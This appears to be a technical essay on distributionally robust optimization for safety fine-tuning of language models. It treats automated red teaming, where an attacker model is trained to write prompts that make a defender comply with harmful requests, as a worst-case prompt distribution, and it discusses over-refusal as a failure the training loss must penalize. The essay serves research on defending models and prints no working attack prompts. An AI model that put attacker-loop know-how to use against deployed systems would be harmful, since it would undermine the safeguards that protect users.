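# Attacker-Generated Prompts as an Ambiguity Set in Distributionally Robust Fine-Tuning

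## Fine-tuning against a worst-case distribution of prompts

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller collection of prompts to improve its answers. In safety fine-tuning, the collection includes requests for harmful material, and the aim is for the model to decline those requests but still answer harmless ones. People wrote the early collections of harmful prompts by hand. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) reports that such prompts increasingly come from a second language model, the attacker, trained to write prompts on which the first model, the defender, fails. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one such attacker, which the company used in training GPT-5.6.

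Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems in which the exact probabilities are unknown. The modeller specifies a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in the set. Training against an attacker is similar, since an adversary picks the hard cases and the model must handle them. But the similarity is useful only if we can say which ambiguity set the attacker represents. Otherwise, it is unclear what a low loss against the attacker proves about other prompts.

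### Average loss and worst-case loss

The prompt loss ℓ(x, θ) is the defender's expected loss on a prompt x, where θ denotes the defender's parameters. The expectation is over the language model's answers, which it samples at random. A natural choice of prompt loss is the probability of a harmful answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a nominal prompt distribution p, usually the empirical distribution of a dataset, and minimizes the average

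L(θ) = E_p[ℓ(x, θ)] = Σ p(x) ℓ(x, θ).

Each prompt counts in proportion to its frequency. An example with invented figures shows how this affects rare prompts. Suppose there are only four types of prompt: ordinary requests, borderline requests, harmful requests in a known attack style, and the same harmful requests rephrased in a way the dataset does not contain.

| Prompt type | Nominal probability | Prompt loss | Share of the average loss |
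|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Known attack style | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Rephrasing absent from the data | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.024 |

The average loss is only 0.024, even though the defender fails on a known style of attack six times in ten. Average-loss training puts little weight on these failures. Eliminating them would lower the average by 0.006, the same as cutting the loss on borderline prompts by two thirds. Fixing the failures on the rephrasing would not lower the average, because the rephrasing has zero weight. The defender may still improve there by generalizing from the other types, but the objective does not reward that improvement.

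If users change a little, so that 2% of all prompts become rephrasings in place of ordinary ones, the same defender's average loss rises from 0.024 to about 0.042. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) starts from the same weakness in text and image classifiers, which often lose accuracy on domains with few training examples when they are trained to minimize average loss.

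DRO replaces the average under p by the largest average over an ambiguity set Q:

min over θ of max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)].

The inner maximum is the defender's highest expected loss over the distributions in Q, with θ held fixed. The outer minimum adjusts θ to reduce that highest loss. This is a zero-sum game because the adversary tries to raise the same quantity that the defender tries to lower. If Q contains the distribution of prompts that users actually send, the inner maximum is an upper bound on the expected loss in use, even when we don't know which distribution in Q that is.

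Everything depends on Q, as the four types show:

- If Q contains only p, the worst case is 0.024 and DRO is ordinary fine-tuning.
- If Q contains every distribution over the first three types, the worst case is 0.60, with all the weight on the known attack style.
- If Q contains every distribution over all four types, the worst case is 0.90, with all the weight on the rephrasing.

The defender is the same in all three cases, so a worst-case loss of 0.60 means very little unless we know which ambiguity set it was computed over.

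### Choosing the ambiguity set

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the idea of optimizing against a worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order before learning the demand. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Early work mostly used sets of this kind, which contain every distribution on a given range that satisfies a few conditions on its moments. Later sets contain all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of a central one. The modeller can tune the radius, and at radius zero the set contains only the central distribution.

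The usual reference for sets around a central distribution is Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues' *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013. In their basic case, the modeller has a fixed list of scenarios and estimates their unknown probabilities from observed frequencies. They then define a region of probability vectors close to the estimate, measuring closeness with an f-divergence, which compares distributions using the ratio of their probabilities. They choose the region's size to make it a confidence set, which at the 95% level contains the true probabilities about 95% of the time if the sample is large enough. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, call the centre of such a region the nominal distribution, which is why p has that name here.

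Ben-Tal and colleagues say the ambiguity set should agree with the available data, have a statistical meaning, and leave an optimization problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. The third requirement has shaped the field considerably because it rules out many otherwise sensible sets. The explicit sets in use today include divergence balls, which reweight prompts already in the data; Wasserstein balls, which move prompts to nearby prompts; and learned adversaries, which are generative models or likelihood ratios.

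Machine learning usually aims for good performance on future data that may differ from the training data. For this purpose, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) requires two things of the ambiguity set Q. Q must contain the distributions that the model will encounter in use, and a single model must be able to do well on every distribution in Q.

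The bound applies only when the first requirement is met. A set over the first three prompt types limits the loss to 0.60 for every mixture of those three. This limit doesn't cover a user who sends only rephrasings, for whom the loss is 0.90. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this as a motive for softer versions of the method, because a standard ambiguity set treats all its members equally and ignores everything outside it.

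The second demand limits how broad Q can be. Putting every conceivable distribution into Q would satisfy the first demand, but the worst of them may be one on which no model can succeed, and training against it wastes effort or harms the model. Michel and colleagues note that avoiding this often requires the correct output for a given input to stay the same across Q, so that only the frequency of the inputs varies.

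This condition is more of a problem for prompts than it sounds. Suppose a security researcher and a criminal might send the same request in the same words, and the defender has no other information about the sender. Suppose also that the loss counts both harmful answers and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). If Q contains one distribution in which every sender of that text is a researcher and another in which every sender is a criminal, a defender that answers with probability a has loss 1 − a on the first and a on the second. The larger of these losses is always at least 0.5, however the defender is trained.

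If the loss doesn't penalize over-refusal, a defender that refuses every prompt has zero loss on every distribution. This removes the difficulty and trivially satisfies the second requirement, but the resulting model is useless. A worst-case objective for safety therefore needs to penalize needless refusals, either in the loss or in a separate term.

### The attacker loop

The practice of attacking one language model with another developed separately from this literature. An early and influential example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and at the time people mostly did it by hand. The paper automated the process by using one model to generate test questions for a target model and a classifier to mark the harmful replies. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters,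 gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million questions from an attacker with no special training. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, the rate passed 40% in the most aggressive setting.

That work trained only the attacker. In their discussion Perez and colleagues suggested training both models together, so that the target improves as the attacker finds its failures. Later systems do this in one form or another, and the loop has roughly these steps:

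1. The attacker writes prompts. It often starts from a seed, such as a harmful request from a dataset, and produces several versions of it.
2. The defender answers each prompt.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the answers. In Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the judge rates on a scale from 0 to 1 how far an answer fulfils the harmful objective. Paulus and colleagues instead have the judge compare two answers and pick one, because language models make such comparisons more reliably than they assign absolute scores.
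4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker, so that prompts with high scores become more probable.
5. The developers train the defender on the prompts that the attacker found, usually with harmless prompts mixed in.
6. The developers return to the first step, and the attacker now faces a defender that has changed.

The fourth step contains the part that matters most for the comparison with DRO. Left to maximize its score alone, an attacker tends to settle on a single successful prompt or to drift into unreadable text. Developers therefore penalize it for departing from a reference model p_ref, typically the language model from which the attacker's training began. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective, which in the present notation, with the prompt loss as the judge's score, is

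max over q of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] − τ KL(q||p_ref).

Here q is the distribution of prompts that the attacker writes, and p_ref is the reference model's distribution. KL(q||p_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p_ref(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Implementations differ in when they update the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training the attacker, then training the defender on its prompts, and repeating until some convergence criterion is met. They consider this inefficient and potentially unstable, so they update both models at every iteration. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone, so that the defender does not dominate from the start, and then alternate between the two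 after a fixed number of steps. They reward the defender for resisting attacks and separately for answering harmless requests helpfully, which keeps it from learning to refuse everything.

The loop's rewards also differ from those in the DRO game, where the adversary maximizes exactly the loss that the model minimizes. Paulus and colleagues argue that this is a poor design for language models, because an attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's succeeds whenever it makes the defender produce gibberish, which is easy and teaches the defender little about safety. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender comply with harmful requests or deflect harmless ones, and they do not count a prompt as a winner if it loses the meaning of the seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a score for the coherence of the attacker's own prompt and its faithfulness to the objective.

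These engineering choices are sensible, but they mean that the prompts the attacker generates most often may not be the ones with the highest prompt loss. The judge adds to this mismatch because the attacker can learn only from failures the judge detects. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may miss whole kinds of failure.

### Which set does the attacker stand for?

In DRO, a researcher first defines an ambiguity set Q and then searches it for the worst distribution. Training an attacker instead produces a distribution q, represented by a model one can sample from, without anyone having specified Q. This leaves open which set, if any, would make q the solution to the inner maximization.

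We can't tell from q alone which ambiguity set it is the worst case of. Suppose that in the four-type example an attacker learns to write only prompts in the known attack style, and the defender's loss against it is 0.60. This q is the worst member of the set of all distributions over the first three types, but also of the set that contains only q. With the first set, 0.60 is an upper bound on the loss for every mixture of ordinary, borderline and known-attack prompts, whereas with the second it is only the loss against this one attacker.

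Third, q may not be the worst member of any set a developer would care about. The attacker may have missed the rephrasing, where the loss is 0.90, because its training stopped early, because the reference model rarely writes that way, or because the judge failed to recognize the harmful answers. In each case the developer sees the same attacker and the same loss of 0.60. The developer can distinguish these cases only by examining the attacker's reference model, the size of its penalty, and how well its training solved the problem it was set.

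## Divergence balls, which reweight prompts already in the data

The most common explicit ambiguity sets in machine learning keep the prompts in the dataset and change only how often each one occurs. Suppose q gives positive probability only to prompts that already have positive probability under p. The expected loss under q is then a weighted average over the original data:

E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x, θ) = E_p[r(x) ℓ(x, θ)].

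Here r(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the likelihood ratio. The adversary chooses only r, which can't be negative and must average 1 under p. A ratio of 3 makes a prompt count three times as much in training. This is convenient for the developer, who can reweight existing prompts instead of collecting new ones.

### Limits on the weights

Without a further restriction, the adversary would put all its weight on the worst prompt in the dataset. A divergence ball limits how far the ratios can stray from 1. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the likelihood ratio and averages the result:

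D_f(q||p) = E_p[f(q(x)/p(x))].

The ball of radius ρ contains every q with D_f(q||p) ≤ ρ. These are the usual choices:

- **KL divergence**, the penalty in the attacker's objective, uses f(t) = t log t. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
- **Chi-squared divergence** uses f(t) = (t − 1)², so it equals the variance of the likelihood ratio under p.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level α is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. As an ambiguity set, it contains every q whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α. CVaR at 10% therefore lets the adversary make any prompt up to ten times as frequent. It fits the definition above if f is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it.

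KL and chi-squared divergence differ most on rare prompts. In the four-type example, the known attack style has nominal probability 0.01. Moving all the weight onto it gives a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the style were ten times rarer, the KL divergence would rise only to about 6.9 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 999.

### The exponential tilt

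The KL worst case is easiest to find with a penalty in place of a fixed radius. For a temperature τ > 0, let the adversary maximize

E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] − τ KL(q||p),

which is the attacker's objective with the dataset p in place of the reference model. Write Z = E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)] and define the exponential tilt

q_τ(x) = p(x) exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives ℓ(x, θ) = τ log(q_τ(x)/p(x)) + τ log Z. Substituting this for the loss in the objective gives, for any q with finite KL(q||p),

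E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] − τ KL(q||p) = τ log Z − τ KL(q||q_τ).

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at q = q_τ, and the penalized value is

τ log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)].

Under the tilt, raising a prompt's loss by the temperature τ multiplies its weight by e, about 2.7, before normalization. When τ is very high, all prompts keep roughly their nominal weights. As τ approaches zero, the weight moves to the highest-loss prompts in the dataset.

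The same calculation solves the problem with a fixed radius. If KL(q||p) ≤ ρ, then for every τ > 0

E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] ≤ E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] + τ(ρ − KL(q||p)) ≤ τ log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)] + τρ.

Each temperature gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the lowest bound is the most useful. If the tilt at some temperature has a KL divergence of exactly ρ, both inequalities become equalities for q = q_τ, so the lowest bound is the worst case itself:

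max over KL(q||p) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] = inf over τ > 0 of {τ log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)] + τρ}.

This dual form replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, τ. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, 2026) prove it with a Lagrange multiplier and use it to train language models. If the radius is larger than the divergence any tilt can reach, the infimum is the limit as τ goes to zero, which equals the highest loss in the data.

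Jin and colleagues also bound the worst-case loss over the chi-squared ball by the mean loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses under p, so a chi-squared adversary in effect penalizes uneven performance. The bound is exact as long as the weights that attain it are all nonnegative.

The table applies each set to the four-type example, with the defender held fixed.

| | Nominal | KL, τ = 0.5 | KL, τ = 0.1 | Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | CVaR at 10% |
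|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on ordinary prompts | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Weight on borderline prompts | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Weight on the known attack style | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the absent rephrasing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.466 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from nominal (nats) | 0 | 0.016 | 2.99 | 0.21 | 2.30 |

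At τ = 0.5, the adversary triples the weight on the known attack style, but the style is so rare that the loss rises only to 0.038. The dual form gives the same loss, as the sum of the penalized value, 0.030, and τρ, 0.008. At τ = 0.1, the adversary puts 76% of the weight on the known attack style, and the loss reaches 0.466.

The CVaR adversary's KL divergence from the nominal distribution is almost as large, yet it produces a loss of only 0.15. Its cap of ten limits the known attack style to 10% of the weight, however badly the defender does there, and the other 90% has to go to borderline prompts. To reach a loss of 0.60, the modeller would need CVaR at 1% or a KL radius of 4.6 nats. Widening either set further would not raise the loss, because 0.60 is the highest loss on any prompt in the data.

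### Why absent prompts keep zero weight

The rephrasing has the highest loss of the four types, 0.90, but gets no weight in any column because its p(x) is zero. The tilt multiplies p(x) by exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ), so the result is also zero. CVaR caps the weight at ten times p(x), which is zero too.

If the nominal distribution p gives the rephrasing zero probability, no KL or chi-squared ball of finite radius around p contains a distribution that gives it positive probability. To see why, suppose p instead gave the rephrasing a tiny probability δ, and the adversary raised it to ε. That prompt would contribute ε log(ε/δ) to the KL divergence and (ε − δ)²/δ to the chi-squared divergence. With ε fixed, both contributions grow without limit as δ shrinks to zero, and the other prompts can't offset them, so both divergences are infinite at δ = 0.

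The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* states the general rule that if f(t)/t increases without bound as t increases, the divergence is finite only when q stays within the support of p. KL and chi-squared both meet this condition. Swapping the two distributions in KL, however, gives an f-divergence for which f(t)/t approaches only 1, so a ball built from it can contain new prompts.

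Total variation can also allow prompts that are absent from the data. It uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|, whose growth rate is ½, and it equals the probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other. At radius 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the mass from ordinary prompts to the rephrasing, which raises the expected loss from 0.024 to 0.0685. Some papers, however, restrict q to the support of p for every f-divergence. The adversary must then move the 5% to the known attack style, and the expected loss is 0.0535.

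*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this property of total variation. Its training data rank several candidate answers to each prompt, and the ranking may be wrong. The nominal distribution puts all its probability on the observed ranking, so a KL ball around it would contain no other distribution. With total variation, the adversary can shift some probability to any other ordering of the K candidates. The worst of the K! orderings is easy to find because it sorts the candidates from the lowest current score to the highest.

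No such shortcut exists for prompts. Moving weight to a close paraphrase adds as much total variation distance as moving it to any other text, so the worst case moves the weight to the most damaging prompt anyone could write. Finding that prompt is the original red-teaming problem. If even one prompt always succeeds, the defender's worst-case loss is at least the radius, however well the defender does on all other prompts.

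KL treats a very rare prompt quite differently from an absent one. Raising a prompt's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds only about 0.15 nats of divergence. The difference matters when the ball is centred on a language model rather than a dataset, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability.

### When reweighting returns the ordinary model

A divergence ball may have little effect on training, even for prompts inside the support. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that in classification, training with an f-divergence ball confined to the support of the training distribution often produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

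Their first theorem concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one. Because all errors are equally bad, the adversary can give every misclassified example the same raised weight and every correct example the same lowered weight. The worst-case loss then depends on the classifier only through its overall error rate, and it rises with that rate until it reaches 1. With a KL radius of 0.1, an error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of about 17%, and 10% becomes about 26%. DRO therefore ranks a classifier with 5% error above one with 10%, just as average loss does, even if the first classifier's errors all fall on one dialect and the second's are spread evenly.

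Developers can't easily train on the 0–1 loss, so they use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. The second theorem assumes a standard loss of this kind, a differentiable f, knowledge of the true training distribution, and a model class that contains every possible function. Under these assumptions, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution.

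The third theorem drops the assumption of an unlimited model class and covers neural networks with a single numerical output. It shows that any point where DRO training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss that puts more emphasis on badly handled examples. With the KL penalty, for example, minimizing τ log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)] at a fixed temperature is the same as minimizing the plain average of exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ), because the logarithm is an increasing function. For KL, training with the steeper loss still aims for the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution.

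These results apply directly to a filter that labels each prompt as one to answer or one to refuse. They apply less well to a defender that generates text, because it samples its answers. Its loss on a prompt is therefore a probability, and the adversary can tell a prompt that fails six times in ten from one that fails once in a hundred. The defender in the example has an average loss of 0.024 and a worst-case loss of 0.466 at τ = 0.1. A defender whose loss is 0.03 on every prompt has a higher average loss, but its worst-case loss is only 0.03. The two objectives rank these defenders in opposite orders, which the first theorem rules out for a 0–1 loss. The theorem does apply in full if the defender always gives its most probable answer and the judge marks each answer as either harmful or not.

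The second theorem's unlimited model class is unrealistic, but a large model may come close to it on a small fine-tuning dataset. If one setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every prompt, it also minimizes every weighted average of those losses, so the weights don't matter. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed something similar in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. When a model is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, algorithms that repeatedly reweight the training examples produce models close to those from ordinary training. Safety fine-tuning often stops well before the model fits its data perfectly, and a penalty on over-refusal may prevent a perfect fit, so reweighting could still make a difference for a defender.

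The practical lesson of the third theorem depends on whether the developer trains and tests with the same loss. Hu and colleagues are pessimistic about classification because models are trained on cross-entropy but tested by counting errors. A developer who fine-tunes on written refusals with the usual next-token loss, and then counts harmful answers, has the same mismatch. Reinforcement learning on the judge's score largely avoids this mismatch, which makes it closer to ordinary regression. For regression, Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can give real robustness but warn that it makes learning very sensitive to outliers. For a defender, an outlier could be a harmless request whose proper answer the judge mistakes for a harmful one. The adversary would raise that request's weight, and the defender's model would learn to refuse it.

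So the equivalence doesn't hold in general for a generative defender, but it does hold when the loss takes only two values, and it holds approximately when the defender can fit all its training prompts.

### Reweighting groups instead of examples

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to set every weight separately. They instead sort the data into groups and let the adversary change only how common each group is, not the mix of examples within it. They tested this with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5 in 12 comparisons on eight datasets, measuring the error after an adversary had reweighted the groups. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting single examples raised this error in nine comparisons, while reweighting groups lowered it in 11. On a letter-recognition dataset, for instance, reweighting groups cut this error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error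 from 14.3% to 19.3%.

Later tests with neural networks were also mixed. Michel and colleagues (2022) ran KL, chi-squared and CVaR balls as baselines on two image and two text datasets, and measured each model's accuracy on its worst subgroup. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the KL ball raised this accuracy from 68.3% to 72.2%, while CVaR lowered it to 44.7%. On a dataset of abusive tweets, all three balls scored below the 19.6% from ordinary training, although results varied a lot between runs. A version of DRO given the true groups reached 85.6% on the bird photographs and 55.2% on the tweets.

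The four-type example favours divergence balls more than a real dataset would, because it already sorts the prompts into groups. In a dataset of thousands of separate prompts, a KL adversary upweights any prompts with high loss, including mislabelled ones. Grouping prompts by attack style would limit this, but only for styles the developer already knows about.

### Divergence balls in language model alignment

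Recent work applies these methods to language models, though the adversary usually reweights something other than prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) reweights preference pairs. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The KL version gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). The temperature τ is fixed in advance, so the effective radius changes as the losses change.

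In their largest experiment, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best answer with the worst. They tested the fine-tuned models on benchmarks unrelated to the reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and τ = 0.01, the instruction-following score rose from 0.62 under ordinary DPO to 0.75, and the mathematics score rose from 0.03 to 0.22. The multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

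Part of the mathematics gain may come from avoiding damage done by ordinary DPO, which left the 8-billion-parameter model with a lower mathematics score than the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored between 0.06 and 0.08. The temperature, τ = 0.01, is very low. By the stated formula, a loss gap of 0.1 between two pairs makes one weight about 22,000 times the other, so a few pairs provide most of the training signal.

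Jin and colleagues' method, Distributionally Robust Token Optimization, reweights parts of answers. It builds on a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewards every token. The method splits each answer into at most eight spans, cutting where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%, since such tokens often mark a new step of reasoning. Each answer in a batch of 256 starts with equal weight, divided evenly among its spans. The adversary then raises the weight of high-loss spans within a KL ball of radius 0.01 or a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1. A prompt can gain weight indirectly if its answer contains high-loss spans, but the adversary never chooses a distribution over prompts.

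The abstract reports gains of 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. These figures come from different versions of the method:

| Test | Ordinary token-level training | KL ball | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| MATH-500 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
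| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

The evidence is encouraging but thin. Each figure comes from a single training run, and 4.4 points on MATH-500 is 22 problems. On LiveCodeBench, plain supervised fine-tuning matched the KL version exactly. The spans do seem to matter for the chi-squared version, whose MATH-500 score fell from 22.4 to 18.6 when the adversary reweighted whole answers instead of spans. Training takes only about 17% longer.

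Jin and colleagues say their method is for natural changes in wording, language and difficulty, and they claim no formal guarantee against adversarial prompts or worst-case safety failures. The support limit also applies to their adversary, which can emphasize any span in the batch but can't produce the model's answer to a prompt that wasn't included.

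## Wasserstein balls, which move prompts to nearby prompts

A Wasserstein ball can include prompts that the dataset lacks. Its adversary moves probability from prompts in the data to other prompts, and longer moves use up more of the ball's radius. The developer therefore has to define a distance between any two prompts, which a divergence ball doesn't require.

### Transport plans and the cost of moving

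Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from prompt x to prompt x′, with c(x, x) = 0. A transport plan π(x, x′) lists how much probability moves from each x to each x′. Adding up the entries that leave x gives p(x), and adding up those that arrive at x′ gives q(x′). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_c(q, p) = min over π of Σ π(x, x′) c(x, x′).

The ball of radius ρ contains every distribution q with W_c(q, p) ≤ ρ. The radius limits only the average distance that probability moves, as measured by c, so the adversary can move a lot of probability a short way or a little probability a long way. If c is finite for every pair of prompts, every prompt can receive some weight.

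To apply this to the four-type example, we can place the types on a line, with ordinary prompts at 0, borderline prompts at 2, the known attack style at 3 and the rephrasing at 4. These positions are invented, like the losses. The transport cost between two types is the distance between their positions.

With a budget of 0.1, the adversary makes the moves that add the most loss per unit of distance. The best move is from borderline prompts to the known attack style, which adds 0.50 over a distance of 1. Moving all the borderline prompts, 9% of the mass, uses 0.09 of the budget. The next best move is from the known attack style to the rephrasing, which adds 0.30 over a distance of 1, and the remaining 0.01 is enough to move 1% of the mass. The worst-case distribution has 90% ordinary prompts, 9% known attacks and 1% rephrasings. Its expected loss is 0.009 + 0.054 + 0.009 = 0.072, three times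 the nominal 0.024. No KL ball around p contains this distribution, because p gives the rephrasing zero probability.

The result depends on the positions as well as the budget. If the rephrasing were at 10 instead of 4, the adversary would do better to use the last 0.01 of the budget to move ordinary prompts to the known attack style. The worst-case loss would hardly change, at 0.071, but the rephrasing would get no weight. A defender trained on that worst case would get no rephrasings in its training data, and the developer couldn't tell this from the loss alone.

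### The dual and the bound of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

As with KL, a penalty makes the worst case easier to find. Let γ ≥ 0 be the price per unit of transport cost, and define

φ_γ(x) = max over x′ of {ℓ(x′, θ) − γ c(x, x′)}.

For any q in the ball, take a transport plan π from p to q that costs at most ρ. Then

E_q[ℓ(x′, θ)] ≤ Σ π(x, x′) [ℓ(x′, θ) − γ c(x, x′)] + γρ ≤ E_p[φ_γ(x)] + γρ.

The first inequality holds because the plan costs at most ρ, and the second because φ_γ(x) is the largest value the bracket can take for that x. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a duality theorem by which the lowest of these bounds is exact when the loss and the cost are continuous:

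max over W_c(q, p) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_p[φ_γ(x)]}.

In the example, the best value of γ is 0.3. There, φ_γ is 0.01 for ordinary prompts, 0.30 for borderline prompts and 0.60 for the known attack style, and its average over all prompts is 0.042. Adding γρ = 0.03 gives 0.072 again.

For a fixed penalty coefficient γ, the Wasserstein adversary replaces each prompt x with the x′ that maximizes ℓ(x′, θ) − γ c(x, x′) and keeps its weight unchanged, whereas the KL adversary keeps the prompts and changes their weights. To train with a Wasserstein penalty, one therefore draws a prompt, searches for its x′, and updates the defender on x′.

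The duality concerns a ball around the dataset, which is only a sample. Write p* for the distribution that produced it and n for the number of examples. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

max over W_c(q, p*) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] ≤ γρ + E_p[φ_γ(x)] + ε_n(t)

for all parameters θ, radii ρ and prices γ at once. The error term ε_n(t) shrinks like 1/√n at a fixed price and grows with the complexity of the model class. The bound is attractive because it covers prompts outside the dataset and uses only quantities that the developer can, in principle, compute.

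The theorem requires the loss to be bounded, which a probability of harmful answers satisfies. The inner maximization is much harder. The bound requires the true maximum φ_γ(x), and a search that stops at a suboptimal x′ returns a smaller value, so the computed "bound" may be lower than the real worst case.

Sinha and colleagues can guarantee finding the true maximum only when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the penalty γ exceeds L. If c is, for example, the squared distance, ℓ(x′, θ) − γ c(x, x′) is then concave in x′, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. For networks built from ReLUs, a common activation function with a kink at zero, they prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

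A large penalty for moving the data means a small radius, so the guarantee covers only what the paper calls small to moderate robustness. With a smaller penalty, the algorithm still runs, but as a heuristic without that guarantee. In tests on handwritten digits, it matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones. Sinha and colleagues also warn that the error term may make the bound too loose for security-critical uses.

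The duality still holds for a finite list of texts, but φ_γ is harder to find for prompts. The loss has no gradient with respect to text, so the developer must search through other texts. There is also little reason to expect the loss to be smooth. Jin and colleagues start from the observation that small changes in wording, format or language can cause large failures in language models. If the loss jumps between neighbouring texts, the developer learns little about the other neighbours by checking a few.

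### What "near" means for text

For safety fine-tuning, a useful transport cost would be small between a harmful request and its translations and paraphrases, and large between that request and harmless ones that look similar. The second condition matters because adversarial training usually keeps the original target output when it changes the input. Sinha and colleagues do this in classification by assigning infinite cost to any change of label. If the adversary turns a harmful request into a similar harmless one and the target remains "refuse", the defender learns to over-refuse. A judge that scores each new prompt afresh avoids this error, but the adversary may still use its budget on unrelated requests.

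Someone could translate the harmless question "How do people lock this door?" into German, put it in the past tense ("How did people lock this door?"), or reverse its intent ("How do people unlock this door?").

| Cost | German translation | Past tense | Reversed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between text embeddings | Depends on the encoder | Probably small | Possibly small |
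| Cost based on meaning | About 0 | About 0, unless the date matters | Large |

Edit distance counts the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into another. It puts the past tense and the reversed question at the same distance from the original, though only one of them keeps the intent. The German version, "Wie schließt man diese Tür ab?", shares no words with the original, so it is as far away as any unrelated six-word sentence that also shares none. A radius large enough to include the translation would also include almost every short question.

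An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a text. With an encoder that turns a whole text into one embedding, the developer can measure the distance between two prompts as the distance between their embeddings. An encoder trained to match sentences across languages should put the translation nearby, while one trained only on English may not. Either encoder may also put the reversed question nearby, because models learn embeddings largely from context, and "lock" and "unlock" occur in similar contexts. These distances depend on the encoder, so the developer would have to measure them for the one being used.

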